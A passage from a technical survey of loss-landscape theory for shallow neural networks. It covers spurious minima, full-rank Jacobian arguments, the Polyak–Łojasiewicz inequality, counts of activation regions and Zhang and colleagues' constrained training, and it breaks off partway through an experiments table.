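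Fewer samples may suffice if the planted network is narrow. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, consider planted networks with r < d neurons and trained networks with m ≥ d, again without regularisation. By counting constraints, they estimate that the planted function becomes the only perfect fit at about

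n = d(r + 1) − r(r + 1)/2.

For d = 100 and r = 9 the threshold is 955, so 1,000 samples would be just enough. They prove the threshold only for r = 1 and large d, where it is 2d. Above the threshold, they prove only that uniqueness has a positive probability. They call perfect fits that differ from the planted network "spurious minima", but these are usually called global minima.

The quadratic results do not carry over to all polynomial activations. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) classifies every critical point for the activation z³, with one input, biases and trained outer weights. The loss is the squared error integrated over an interval, and the target is a non-constant affine function. For the target x on [−1, 1], the network computes 1.4x³ at every spurious minimum, with a loss of about 0.107. These minima occur at every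 width from three upwards, although three neurons can represent x exactly. At each of them, exactly one neuron slopes in the same direction as the target and all the others slope the opposite way, which is the same sign pattern as on a plateau with a negative definite inner Hessian. Earlier work cited in the paper found no spurious minima for the quadratic activation in this setting. With that activation, biases allow a neuron with either sign of outer weight to slope in either direction.

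### Classification with separable data or separate subspaces

In classification, only the sign of the output has to match the label, and this weaker goal permits theorems for activations such as softplus. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, use labels y_i = ±1 and the average of ℓ(−y_i f(x_i)) as the loss. Their network is the sum of two parts that both receive the input. One is a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons and an output bias, and the other can be any network, including a constant. They prove that every local minimum classifies all training samples correctly if the loss function ℓ meets these conditions:

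- ℓ(z) is never negative, and it is at least 1 for z ≥ 0, so the average loss is at least the share of misclassified samples.
- ℓ is sufficiently smooth and never decreases.
- The derivative of ℓ is zero exactly when z ≤ −z_0, for some positive z_0.

A smoothed hinge loss such as max(0, z + 1)⁷ satisfies all three. The remaining assumptions differ between the two theorems. In the table, D₊ and D₋ are the dimensions of the subspaces that contain the positive and negative samples, D is the dimension of the space they span together, and Δ = D − max{D₊, D₋}.

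| | Linearly separable classes | Classes on different subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes | Neither subspace contains the other, and samples of each class fill its subspace |
| Activation | Twice differentiable, σ′ > 0 everywhere | Analytic, σ″ > 0 everywhere |
| Examples | Sigmoid, softplus | Softplus, quadratic |
| Derivatives of ℓ | At least 3 | At least 6 |
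| Neurons | At least 1 | At least 2 max{n/Δ, D₊, D₋} |

For 1,000 samples on two 50-dimensional subspaces that share only the origin, D is 100 and Δ is 50, so the bound is 2 max{20, 50, 50} = 100 neurons. With 10,000 samples, it rises to 400. If the subspaces share all but one of their dimensions, Δ is 1 and the bound is 2n, so the theorem no longer covers narrow networks. For quadratic neurons, any width above D is enough regardless of the number of samples, so 101 neurons suffice in the first example.

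For separable data, a short argument shows how the assumptions combine. Let λ_i ≥ 0 be the derivative of ℓ at sample i, and let u be a vector with y_i u·x_i > 0 for every sample. If neuron j has a non-zero outer weight, the gradient with respect to w_j can vanish only if

Σ_i λ_i y_i σ′(w_j·x_i) x_i = 0.

Taking the inner product with u turns the left side into a sum of non-negative terms, so every λ_i must be zero. By the last condition on ℓ, every sample is then on the correct side with a margin of at least z_0. If the outer weight is zero, changing w_j does not change the loss. At a local minimum, Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(w·x_i) must then be zero for all w near w_j, and differentiating it with respect to w gives the same equation. The argument relies on separability and the positive slope of σ, and it holds for any number of neurons.

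When the classes lie on different subspaces, what matters is that each class occupies some direction that the other lacks. Quadratic neurons show this most clearly. For m > d and quadratic neurons, Liang and colleagues prove that every local minimum classifies correctly, whatever the second part of the network, if and only if

Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ

has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue for all λ_i ≥ 0 with equal, positive totals in the two classes. A direction that only the positive samples occupy gives this matrix a positive value, and a direction that only the negative samples occupy gives it a negative one.

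Separable data can violate the criterion. For example, with a positive sample at x = 2 and a negative one at x = −1, the matrix is the single number 4λ − λ > 0. If all hidden weights and the output bias are zero and all outer weights are negative, the network outputs 0 on both samples. A small change to the parameters gives the outputs β − 4q at 2 and β − q at −1, where q ≥ 0 and β is the new bias. Increasing q lowers the output on the positive sample four times as much as on the negative one. With the smoothed hinge loss, no choice of β compensates for this, so the original point is a local minimum at every width. The network at this point classifies both samples as positive, although the function x² − 2 separates them.

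Liang and colleagues give counterexamples for most of the other conditions as well.

| Change | What can happen |
|---|---|
| ReLU in an ordinary feedforward network | For every dataset, some local minimum misclassifies at least as many samples as the smaller class contains |
| Leaky ReLU, different subspaces | For some distributions, a local minimum with errors exists with probability close to 1 for large n |
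| Sigmoid, different subspaces | For some distributions, a local minimum with errors exists with positive probability |
| Squared loss | Even global minima can misclassify samples |
| Logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^z) | Every critical point misclassifies a sample, and with different subspaces no local minima exist |

The counterexamples for the activations also hold with more neurons than samples. In the counterexample for squared loss, half the data are positive and lie at x = 5/4, and the other half are negative and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best linear fit changes sign at x = 7/8 and so misclassifies a sixteenth of the data, although a threshold anywhere between 1 and 5/4 would make no errors. A global minimum and zero misclassification are therefore separate conclusions, and the theorems are about zero misclassification. Under the logistic loss, scaling up the output of a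 perfect classifier always lowers the loss, so no perfect classifier is a critical point.

### Skip connections

The one-hidden-layer part of this architecture acts as a skip connection around the other, possibly deep, part. It differs from the identity connections of residual networks, which add a block's input to its output. Liang and colleagues show that an identity connection around a ReLU block does not give the same guarantee, even when the classes lie on different subspaces. Other theorems on residual architectures bound the loss at local minima relative to that of the best linear predictor. This bound can be large when the target is not linear.

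Zimmermann and colleagues obtain an exact fit with the trained linear term b·x described earlier. This term removes the spurious minima with non-negative outer weights when the planted ReLU network has positive outer weights, weight vectors that lie in one plane, and a width r of at most m.

One input dimension is enough to show what the linear term does. Let the planted function be max(0, x), and train v·max(0, wx) on half the expected squared error. At (v, w) = (0, −1) the loss is ¼. For w near −1, the neuron is active only for negative x, where the planted function is zero, so the loss is ¼ + ¼v²w². The point is a spurious local minimum because the neuron points the wrong way. With the linear term, however,

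x + max(0, −x) = max(0, x),

so the reversed neuron fits the planted function exactly with b = 1 and v = 1.

More generally, max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z. Under a symmetric distribution such as the Gaussian, the absolute-value part and the linear part are uncorrelated, so the expected loss is the sum of one term for each part. With the skip connection, b fits the linear part, which the neurons would otherwise have to fit along with the absolute-value part. Only the loss of a network with activation ½|z| remains. Reversing a weight vector then leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin.

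The rest of the proof uses the order of these lines around a circle. Zimmermann and colleagues show that at a spurious minimum the trained and planted lines would have to alternate, which is impossible if m > r. If m = r, they find a direction of negative curvature. This argument requires both positive outer weights and the planar arrangement. The researchers found the proofs with the help of language models and published versions that the proof checker Lean accepts.

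They also prove that, for networks with two input dimensions and no linear term, every critical point with positive outer weights has at most 2r distinct neuron directions. With more than 2r neurons, some must point in the same direction, so duplicated neurons are unavoidable at any of these points that are spurious minima.

The theorem does not cover the minima that Safran and Shamir found, because their six or more orthogonal planted vectors do not fit in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that their theorem holds for planted weight vectors in any arrangement, but know of no replacement for the circular order in higher dimensions.

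## Regions where the Jacobian has full rank

For narrow networks with general activations, data and labels, the positive results are local, and many of them depend on the rank of the Jacobian J.

### The full-rank lemma

Let the residual be e = f − y. As noted earlier, when J has rank n the gradient Jᵀe is zero only if e = 0, so every differentiable critical point with a full-rank Jacobian has zero training loss. This rules out saddles and local maxima with positive loss as well as spurious minima, because the proof uses only the fact that the gradient is zero. The proof also works for any other loss that is convex in the outputs, with e_i replaced by the derivative of the loss with respect to output i.

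The Jacobian J has md columns, so the lemma can apply once the network has about n/d neurons. The argument for wide networks instead needs n neurons to give the feature matrix Φ full rank.

The lemma does not guarantee that a critical point with a full-rank Jacobian exists. For example, no critical point exists for one sigmoid neuron with input weight w and its outer weight fixed at 1, trained on one sample x = 1 with label 2. The derivative of the output with respect to w is always positive, so J has rank 1 everywhere. But the output never reaches 1, and gradient descent sends w towards infinity while the loss falls towards ½.

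The lemma also does not guarantee that training stays among full-rank points. The quadratic neuron's Jacobian, (w², 2vw), has rank 1 whenever w ≠ 0, but the gradient flow from (v, w) = (−1, 0.5) described earlier converges to a spurious minimum near (−0.94, 0), where the rank is 0. Zhang and colleagues raise both objections to the two papers in which they find the argument.

### From full rank to a bound on the loss

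The earlier of these papers is by Soudry and Carmon (2016), *No bad local minima*. They study leaky ReLU networks in which a fixed random number multiplies each neuron's output on each sample. This imitates dropout, a training method that also multiplies neuron outputs by random factors. If md ≥ n, then for almost all inputs and noise values, every differentiable local minimum has zero loss. (Non-differentiable points are those where some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero on some sample.)

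For a fixed sign pattern, row i of J consists of the products of the neurons' slopes on sample i with the coordinates of x_i. The noise makes the slopes generic, and n generic rows of this kind are linearly independent if n ≤ md. There are only finitely many sign patterns, so the exceptional inputs and noise values for all patterns together still have measure zero. Outside this exceptional set, the rows are linearly independent for all weights at once.

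The noise is essential because without it, leaky ReLU networks have spurious minima for every dataset that no affine function fits. At those minima, all neurons can have the same slope on every sample, which limits the rank of J to d, or d + 1 with biases. The noise removes these minima by giving each sample its own slopes, but it also means the network is no longer a fixed function of its input.

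With two or more hidden layers, setting all weights to zero makes J zero, so there is always a critical point where J has low rank. Soudry and Carmon therefore fix the earlier layers at random values and train only the last two layers of weights. Their conclusion then holds if the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers is at least n. For 1,000 samples, 32 neurons in each of these two layers are enough.

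In practice, training stops at a small gradient and not at a zero one, and full rank alone then gives no useful bound on the loss. If s is the smallest singular value of J, the available bound is

‖f − y‖ ≤ ‖Jᵀ(f − y)‖ / s.

At (v, w) = (−0.94, 0.01), for instance, the quadratic neuron has a full-rank Jacobian, but s is only about 0.019. The gradient of ½(v w² − 1)² also has norm of about 0.019, although the residual has size of about 1.

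*Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions* (Xie, Liang and Song, 2016) gives a lower bound on s for ReLU networks with outer weights ±1 and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The bound depends on how diverse the neurons are, measured by comparing the similarity of pairs of hidden weight vectors with the average for random directions. If all the hidden weight vectors are equal, J has rank at most d, and if they are nearly equal, s is small.

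The theorem shows that if m and d are both at least of order n^β, up to logarithmic factors, then the loss is at most a constant times the squared norm of the gradient for all but a small fraction of weights. The exponent β, which is between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the eigenvalues of a kernel associated with ReLU decay. The result covers some narrow networks, but only for high-dimensional inputs.

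Xie and colleagues tested experimentally whether gradient descent ends among these weights, but did not prove that it does. Their experiment used 50 input dimensions, a planted network of 50 neurons and 5,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent. As the width m grew, the squared deviation from uniform diversity shrank slightly more slowly than 1/m but faster than 1/√m, so the trained neurons remained reasonably diverse.

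### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

A lower bound on the singular values also controls the speed of training and the distance that the weights travel. Let L = ½‖f − y‖², and suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least μ > 0. Then

½‖∇L‖² = ½ eᵀJJᵀe ≥ ½ μ‖e‖² = μL.

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It ensures that the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, even where the loss is not convex. In the two-neuron example with J written out earlier, μ is about 2.8 and L is ½, so the right side is about 1.4, while the left side is 8.

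Liu, Zhu and Belkin build a local theory on this inequality in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020). They also show that it cannot hold for all labels at a point where J has rank below n. At such a point some non-zero vector a satisfies Jᵀa = 0, so the labels y = f − a give a zero gradient but a positive loss. If a network has fewer weights than samples, J has rank below n at every point.

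Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μL. Hence L(t) ≤ e^(−2μt) L(0). The inequality also limits how far the weights move. Their speed is ‖∇L‖, and √L falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2) times that speed. Since √L cannot fall below zero, the whole path has length at most

√(2L(0)/μ) = ‖f(0) − y‖ / √μ,

where f(0) is the vector of initial outputs. If the inequality holds throughout a ball of this radius around the starting point, the flow cannot leave the ball. Because the path has finite length, the weights converge, and the loss at the limit is zero. A bound on a large enough ball therefore establishes both that a perfect fit exists and that training reaches it.

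For gradient descent with finite steps, Liu and colleagues use a ball of radius 2K‖f(0) − y‖/μ, where K bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. With a small enough step size η, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ. Their version for stochastic gradient descent holds with probability 1 − δ and uses a ball whose radius is proportional to n/δ. None of these results depends on the landscape outside the ball.

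Two starting points for the quadratic neuron show when the argument works. Here JJᵀ is the number w⁴ + 4v²w².

- From (v, w) = (1, 0.9), the residual has size 0.19. Within a distance of 0.15, v is at least 0.85 and w at least 0.75, so JJᵀ is at least 1.94. The path has length at most 0.19/√1.94 ≈ 0.14, so it stays inside the ball and ends at a perfect fit.
- From (−1, 0.5), the residual has size 1.25 and JJᵀ is about 1.06 at the start. The ball would need a radius of at least 1.21. But the line w = 0, where JJᵀ is zero, is only 0.5 away, so no ball satisfies the condition. This is the starting point from which the flow reaches the spurious minimum.

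How much of the weight space satisfies the inequality for some small μ depends on the size of the set where J loses rank. For a network with p weights, Liu and colleagues expect this set to have p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, and *Fit without fear* (2021) gives the same count. The count is correct for matrices whose entries can be chosen freely, but a network's Jacobian has structure that can make the count wrong. For example, with p = 2 and n = 1, the count implies that J loses rank only at isolated points, but the quadratic neuron's Jacobian vanishes on the entire line w = 0.

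### Very wide networks near random weights

Very wide networks satisfy the inequality on a large enough ball around random initial weights. The simplest case has inputs of length 1, fixed outer weights ±1 and an output divided by √m. The entry of JJᵀ for samples i and k is then

(x_i·x_k) · (1/m) Σ_j σ′(w_j·x_i) σ′(w_j·x_k).

The Jacobian's Gram matrix, JJᵀ, is an average over m independent neurons, so as m grows it approaches a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel of the infinitely wide network. For ReLU, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the kernel's entry for two inputs at angle θ as cos θ (π − θ)/(2π), which equals ½ on the diagonal. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is about 0.33. At 10 degrees it falls to 0.035, because the network can barely change one output without changing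 the other.

The eigenvalue also has to stay positive during training. With a smooth activation, the second derivatives of the output with respect to w_j are ±σ″(w_j·x) x xᵀ/√m, and the mixed second derivatives for different neurons are zero. The full matrix of second derivatives therefore has norm of order 1/√m. If the weights move a distance R, each row of J changes by at most order R/√m. The distance needed to reach a perfect fit does not grow with m, so at large enough width J hardly changes along the way. Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ if the norm of the second derivatives is at most

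(λ₀ − μ) / (2K√n R)

throughout the ball.

ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so Du and colleagues used a different argument in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018). With fixed outer weights, JJᵀ depends on the hidden weights only through which neurons are active on which samples. If a neuron with standard Gaussian initial weights moves by at most ρ, it can switch on or off for a given input only if its weighted sum started within ρ of zero, which has probability below 0.8ρ. In a wider network each neuron moves less, so a smaller fraction of them switch.

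Their theorem requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³), where κ is the scale of the initial weights and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The dependence on λ₀ can matter as much as the dependence on n. For example, reducing the angle between two inputs from 60 to 10 degrees lowers λ₀ enough to multiply the required width by more than 8,000.

Liu and colleagues extend the theory to networks with several hidden layers. For one hidden layer and a linear output, their result requires a width of order nR⁸/(λ₀ − μ)², up to logarithmic factors, where R also depends on n. Both K and the initial residual can grow like √n, in which case R grows like n and the required width like n⁹.

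Convergence does not require JJᵀ to stay nearly constant. If the output passes through a non-linear function with slope at least r, JJᵀ may change considerably during training, but its smallest eigenvalue remains at least r² times the bound for the linear output, so convergence still follows.

All these theorems concern a ball around a random starting point, so they are compatible with the spurious minima that ReLU networks of any width have for almost every dataset. At widths near n/d, the proof no longer limits how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues point out that training can then reach a critical point where J has low rank, so they constrain the weights.

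### Counting the regions of a ReLU network

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) counts the regions where the Jacobian J has full rank instead of controlling its singular values. This allows much smaller widths but does not prove convergence.

These activation regions are the cells from Liu's analysis. Each region has an activation pattern, an m by n matrix A of zeros and ones in which A_ji = 1 if neuron j is active on sample i. Inside the region, block j of row i of J is v_j A_ji x_iᵀ. If no outer weight is zero, the rank of J depends only on A and the inputs, so it is the same throughout the region.

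A full-rank region therefore has no bad local minimum in its interior. This is a stronger conclusion than full rank at almost all weights gives for smooth networks, but low-rank regions have positive volume.

The main theorem concerns networks without biases and holds for generic data. Its proof treats the pattern as a random binary matrix.

1. Divide the samples into groups of at most m. If md ≥ n, this takes at most d groups.
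2. Choose every entry of A by a fair coin toss. The columns of A belonging to one group are then independent unless a random m by m binary matrix is singular. Bourgain, Vu and Wood proved that the probability of this is at most C · 0.72^m for some constant C.
3. Set all the inputs in group k equal to the k-th coordinate vector. Rows of J from different groups now have their non-zero entries in different places, and rows from the same group are independent by step 2. So J has rank n for this artificial dataset.
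4. For a fixed pattern, the n by n subdeterminants of J are polynomials in the inputs. Since one of them is non-zero for the artificial dataset, it is non-zero for almost every dataset. There are finitely many patterns, so almost every dataset works for all the patterns that passed step 2.

The share of patterns with low rank is therefore at most the number of groups times C · 0.72^m. With 1,000 samples, 40 input dimensions and m = 25 neurons, there are 40 groups, so the bound is 0.011C.

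A width of n/d is not always enough. In the earlier example with n = d, coordinate vectors as inputs and a single neuron, J has full rank only if the neuron is active on every sample, which happens in one of the 2^d activation patterns. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also require m to be at least of order log(n/(εd)), where ε is the permitted fraction of regions where J lacks full rank.

This condition is too weak when d is large. If no neuron is active on a sample, J has a row of zeros, and a random pattern contains such a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−m))ⁿ. For 10 neurons and 1,000 samples, the probability is 62%. If d = n, the stated condition does not depend on n, but at any fixed width this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The random matrix argument proves the result when m ≥ n/d and m is at least of order log(n/ε).

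### What "most regions" means

The theorem counts all 2^(nm) binary matrices, including those that no weights can produce. A neuron without a bias divides the inputs by a hyperplane through the origin, and for inputs in general position the number of possible divisions is

2 Σ_k (n − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

For n = 10 samples in d = 2 dimensions, a single neuron can realise 20 of the 1,024 conceivable activation patterns. With five neurons, there are as many hidden weights as samples, and only about three patterns in a billion are realisable. A theorem that allows exceptions for 1% of patterns could then hold even if every region that exists were bad.

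Adding neurons does not help in this example, because each one multiplies the realisable share by about 0.02 but the bound on the bad share by about 0.72. The bound becomes informative about realisable regions only if a single neuron can produce more than 72% of all patterns, which takes slightly more than n/2 input dimensions.

Karhadkar and colleagues address the problem in three settings. In the simplest, d ≥ n and the inputs are in general position, so every activation pattern is realisable and the theorem applies to actual regions. J then has full rank exactly when every sample activates at least one neuron. For n = d = 1,000, 17 neurons are enough for J to have full rank in at least 99% of regions (ε = 1%).

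The second setting has one-dimensional inputs and neurons with biases. Each neuron is active on all inputs to one side of a threshold, which gives 2n patterns per neuron and (2n)^m non-empty regions. J has full rank if the neurons' thresholds between them separate every pair of neighbouring inputs and some neuron is active on all inputs. By the coupon collector's argument, which bounds how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set, all but a share ε of the non-empty regions qualify if

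m ≥ 2n log(n/ε).

For 1,000 samples and ε = 1%, the required width is about 23,000 neurons, so the theorem applies only to wide networks. The proof for the boundaries between regions uses Φ instead of J. Neurons with suitably ordered thresholds give Φ a triangular block with positive diagonal entries, so Φ has rank n. At the same width, most regions therefore also have no bad minima on their boundaries, where the loss is not differentiable in the hidden weights.

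Counting regions gives small and large regions equal weight, so the remaining results measure volume. For one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1 that are at least φ apart, if m ≥ (4/φ) log(n/ε), full-rank regions fill at least a fraction 1 − ε of the box in which all hidden weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, this condition again requires about 23,000 neurons.

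For inputs of any dimension, the volume result uses Gaussian weights and a separation condition on the data. Let a be the vector of zeros and ones that records on which samples a random neuron is active. The condition is that u·a is non-zero with probability at least γ for every non-zero vector u. As long as J has not reached full rank, each further neuron then has a probability of at least γ of adding an independent pattern. The Jacobian has rank n with probability at least 1 − ε if

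m ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

The constant γ cannot exceed ½, because a neuron is inactive on any given sample half of the time. It equals ½ for orthogonal inputs and is at most θ/π if two inputs are at an angle θ. The theorem therefore requires many neurons in low dimensions. Among ten inputs in the plane, at least two are within 36 degrees of each other, so γ is at most 0.2, and the formula requires at least 1,120 neurons for ε = 1%.

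| Setting | What "most" measures | Sufficient width | Example with ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any d, generic inputs | All binary patterns | n/d and order log(n/ε) | Depends on the constant C |
| d ≥ n | Non-empty regions | Order log(n/ε) | 17 for n = d = 1,000 |
| d = 1, with biases | Non-empty regions | 2n log(n/ε) | 23,000 for n = 1,000 |
| d = 1, inputs at least φ apart | Volume of a box | (4/φ) log(n/ε) | 23,000 for n = 1,000, evenly spaced |
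| Any d, separation γ | Gaussian probability | (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1) | At least 339 for n = 1,000, d = 100 |

In the last example, the formula gives a narrow network only if γ is above about 0.28. For inputs with more than one dimension but far fewer than n, the paper does not prove that most non-empty regions, by count, are good. Karhadkar and colleagues list this range as open. Their theorem for deeper networks also counts all patterns, and it requires slightly more than n neurons in the last hidden layer.

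### Experiments on rank and on perfect fits

The experiments suggest that the width needed is much smaller than the volume theorem requires. Karhadkar and colleagues used Gaussian inputs and drew the initial weights and biases uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m. For each combination of n, d and m, they computed the rank of J in 100 trials. At fixed d, the width at which J usually had full rank grew linearly with n, and the slope decreased as d increased, consistent with a width proportional to n/d. When d grew in proportion to n, the required width appeared constant. Logarithmic growth would be hard to distinguish from a constant width, since for d ≥ n it would add only about one neuron each time n doubles.

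A region where the Jacobian has full rank may not contain a perfect fit. For one-dimensional inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues prove that all but at most a fraction ε of non-empty regions contain one if at least 2n log(2n/ε) neurons have positive outer weights and at least that number have negative ones. With 1,000 samples and ε = 1%, this requires about 49,000 neurons in total. In each such region, the perfect fits form a flat piece of dimension 2m − n in the space of hidden weights and biases.

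They tested this by sampling regions at random and solving a quadratic program in each to check whether any weights there fit the labels exactly. The inputs had one, two or five dimensions. The labels came from a quadratic polynomial, from a planted network of the same architecture, or from uniform random numbers. With one input dimension and 140 sampled regions per setting, the width at which most regions contained a perfect fit was close to n log n, and more regions contained one for the polynomial labels than for the other two kinds. With two and five dimensions and 100 sampled regions per setting, most regions also contained a perfect fit.

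## A constrained training problem for narrow networks

A full-rank Jacobian at the start of training does not guarantee that a perfect fit is nearby, or that the Jacobian will stay full-rank as the weights change. Zhang and colleagues address both problems for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and at least 2n/d neurons (20 neurons for n = 1,000 samples and d = 100 input dimensions). They choose starting weights at which the network outputs zero and prove that perfect fits exist arbitrarily close to the starting hidden weights. They then train under constraints that keep the hidden weights in a small ball.

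### The mirrored initialisation

The theorems rest on three assumptions.

- The width m is even and at least 2n/d.
- The activation is analytic, has bounded slope, is zero at 0 and nowhere else, and has infinitely many non-zero terms in its power series.
- The inputs are independent draws from a continuous distribution. The labels can be any real numbers.

Zhang and colleagues list sigmoid, softplus and tanh (a rescaled sigmoid with values between −1 and 1) as qualifying activations. Of these, only tanh satisfies the second assumption as written, because sigmoid and softplus are never zero. The slip is harmless because the proof uses the assumption only to show that J has full rank, and the rank theorem by Madden and Thrampoulidis covers all analytic activations that are not polynomials.

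The starting weights come from a mirrored version of LeCun's initialisation, a standard random scheme. Half of the neurons receive Gaussian weights, with variance 1/d for the hidden weights and 1/m for the outer ones. Each remaining neuron copies the hidden weights of one neuron in the first half and has the negative of its outer weight. The outputs of each pair cancel, so the network initially outputs zero for every input.

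The width must be at least 2n/d, rather than n/d, because of the copying. The two blocks of J for each pair are equal up to sign, so only m/2 neurons contribute to the rank. These neurons have md/2 hidden weights in total, and this number must be at least n.

Zhang and colleagues prove that J has rank n with probability 1 by applying the determinant argument from the theorem on wide networks to an n by n submatrix of J. The determinant is analytic in the inputs as well as the weights, so they only need to find one dataset for which it is non-zero. To construct it, they place each group of samples on its own coordinate axis, which splits the submatrix into blocks. Each block, except for one simpler one, is the feature matrix of a small network with activation σ′ and as many neurons as samples, so the argument for wide networks applies to it.

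### A perfect fit close to the start

Let w⁰ be the starting hidden weights. By Theorem 1, every ball of sufficiently small radius ε around w⁰ contains hidden weights that, combined with suitable non-zero outer weights, fit all labels exactly. The proof has three steps.

1. Since J has rank n, some n of the hidden weights have linearly independent columns in J. Let only these weights move.
2. By the inverse function theorem, a smooth map whose derivative is invertible at a point maps a small neighbourhood of that point onto a neighbourhood of its image. The outputs start at zero, so hidden weights within ε of the start can produce every output vector of some small length δ. One of these vectors is δy/‖y‖, which is proportional to the labels.
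3. The outputs are linear in the outer weights. Multiplying all outer weights by ‖y‖/δ therefore turns the outputs into y.

Suppose a network has one pair of tanh neurons with hidden weights w_1 and w_2 and outer weights v and −v. On the single sample x = 1, with label 1, its output is v(tanh w_1 − tanh w_2). If (w_1, w_2) must stay within a radius of 0.1 of (1, 1), the difference in brackets can reach about 0.059, so v must be at least about 16.8 to fit the label. With a radius of 0.01, v must be at least about 168.

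An ordinary random start does not have this property. When m < n, the feature matrix Φ has rank m at such a start, so its column space changes only slightly within a small ball around it. Almost every label vector lies outside this m-dimensional space, so a small enough ball contains no perfect fit. At the mirrored start, the two columns of each pair coincide, so Φ has rank at most m/2. An arbitrarily small move separates them, and the direction of their difference depends on the direction of the move.

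Theorem 1 also states that every critical point in the ball is a perfect fit if all its outer weights are non-zero. This follows from the full-rank lemma, since J has rank n near w⁰ and non-zero outer weights only rescale its columns. One non-zero outer weight in each pair would be enough in a small enough ball, because either neuron can supply the pair's contribution to the rank.

The ball's permitted radius is proportional to the smallest singular value of J at the start, so the ball can be tiny. Spurious minima may exist outside it. The theorem also does not cover critical points inside the ball where both outer weights of a pair are zero. Gradient descent can leave the ball, particularly when the network is narrow.

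### Why the boundary creates no bad minima

Simply forcing the weights to stay in the ball could create bad minima on its boundary, as the quadratic neuron in a box showed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by also keeping the outer weights in opposite pairs throughout training. The network becomes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j (σ(w_j·x) − σ(w_{j+m/2}·x)), with j running from 1 to m/2,

and they minimise the squared loss under three constraints:

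- ‖w − w⁰‖ ≤ ε
- v_j ≥ ζ for every j, where ζ is a small positive number
- v_j ≤ κv_k for all j and k, where κ is a finite number of at least 1

The bound ζ keeps the outer weights away from zero, where J would lose rank. The bound κ stops some outer weights from becoming much larger than others, but all of them can grow together. Every KKT point of this problem has a loss of order ε² (Theorem 2).

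At a KKT point in the interior of the ball, the gradient with respect to the hidden weights is zero, so the loss is zero. At a KKT point on the boundary, the direction of steepest descent for the hidden weights can point straight outwards from w⁰. But moving slightly further out has almost the same effect as multiplying all outputs by a number slightly above 1, because the outputs are zero at w⁰ and nearly linear in the hidden weights close to it. Increasing all outer weights in proportion has exactly that effect and is always permitted, so it cannot lower the loss to first order at a KKT point. Moving outwards can therefore hardly lower the loss either.

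A short calculation makes this precise. Let e = f − y be the residual at a KKT point on the boundary, and let Δ = w − w⁰, which has length ε. The KKT condition for the hidden weights is Jᵀe = −λΔ with λ ≥ 0. The permitted scaling of the outer weights gives e·f ≥ 0. Since the outputs are zero at w⁰, Taylor's theorem gives f = JΔ − R, with

‖R‖ ≤ ½√n v_max c ε²,

where v_max is the largest outer weight and c bounds the second derivatives of the outputs when all outer weights have size 1. Combining these,

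0 ≤ e·f = −λε² − e·R, so ‖Jᵀe‖ = λε ≤ ½√n v_max c ε‖e‖.

Let s be the smallest singular value that J would have if all outer weights had size 1, and let v_min be the smallest outer weight. Then ‖Jᵀe‖ ≥ v_min s‖e‖, and because v_max/v_min is at most κ,

s‖e‖ ≤ ½√n κ c ε‖e‖.

### What the constant in O(ε²) contains

The proof by Zhang and colleagues follows a similar route but bounds the residual on the right-hand side by a constant, which leaves ‖e‖ of order ε. If the labels have size at most C and ζ is negligible, their estimates give a loss of at most about

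40 (nκcCε/s)².

The bound grows with the square of n and becomes very large when J is close to losing rank. For labels of size C, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of ½nC². The bound is lower than that loss only if ε is below about s/(9κc√n).

Keeping ‖e‖ on both sides of the inequality gives a stronger result than the theorem states. If ε < 2s/(κc√n), the inequality can hold only for e = 0, so every KKT point is a perfect fit. This range of radii is about 18 times as wide as the range in which the published bound improves on a constant output of zero, but it still covers only very small balls.

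The outer weights must grow as the ball shrinks. For inputs of length at most 1 and an activation with slope at most 1, the outputs of the paired network cannot exceed v_max √m ε, so fitting a label of size 1 requires

v_max ≥ 1/(√m ε).

With 20 neurons and ε = 0.1, the largest outer weight must be at least 2.2, ten times the standard deviation of the starting values. With ε = 0.001, it must be at least 224. Large outer weights also increase the loss's curvature in the hidden weights by a factor of order 1/ε², so gradient descent needs correspondingly smaller steps to remain stable.

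### Experiments

The experiments use projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest permitted point. Zhang and colleagues set ζ = 0.001 and κ = 1. Taken literally, κ = 1 forces all the v_j to be equal, but their published code only lowers the largest v_j to the value of the smallest after each step. So the method they tested differs somewhat from the one in the theorem.

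The main test is a regression problem with 1,000 random unit vectors in 200 dimensions as inputs. Each label is the square of the sum of the input's coordinates. A tanh network without biases gives opposite outputs for x and −x, while this label is the same for both, so a low training loss can only come from memorising the samples. The widths ranged from 20 to 1,200 neurons (here 2n/d = 10), and the radii from 0.1 to 10, with a radius of 1,000 as the unconstrained case. Each run lasted two million steps, and Zhang and colleagues report the best result over several step sizes.

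| Method | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Mirrored start, paired outer weights, ball | Low at every width and radius |
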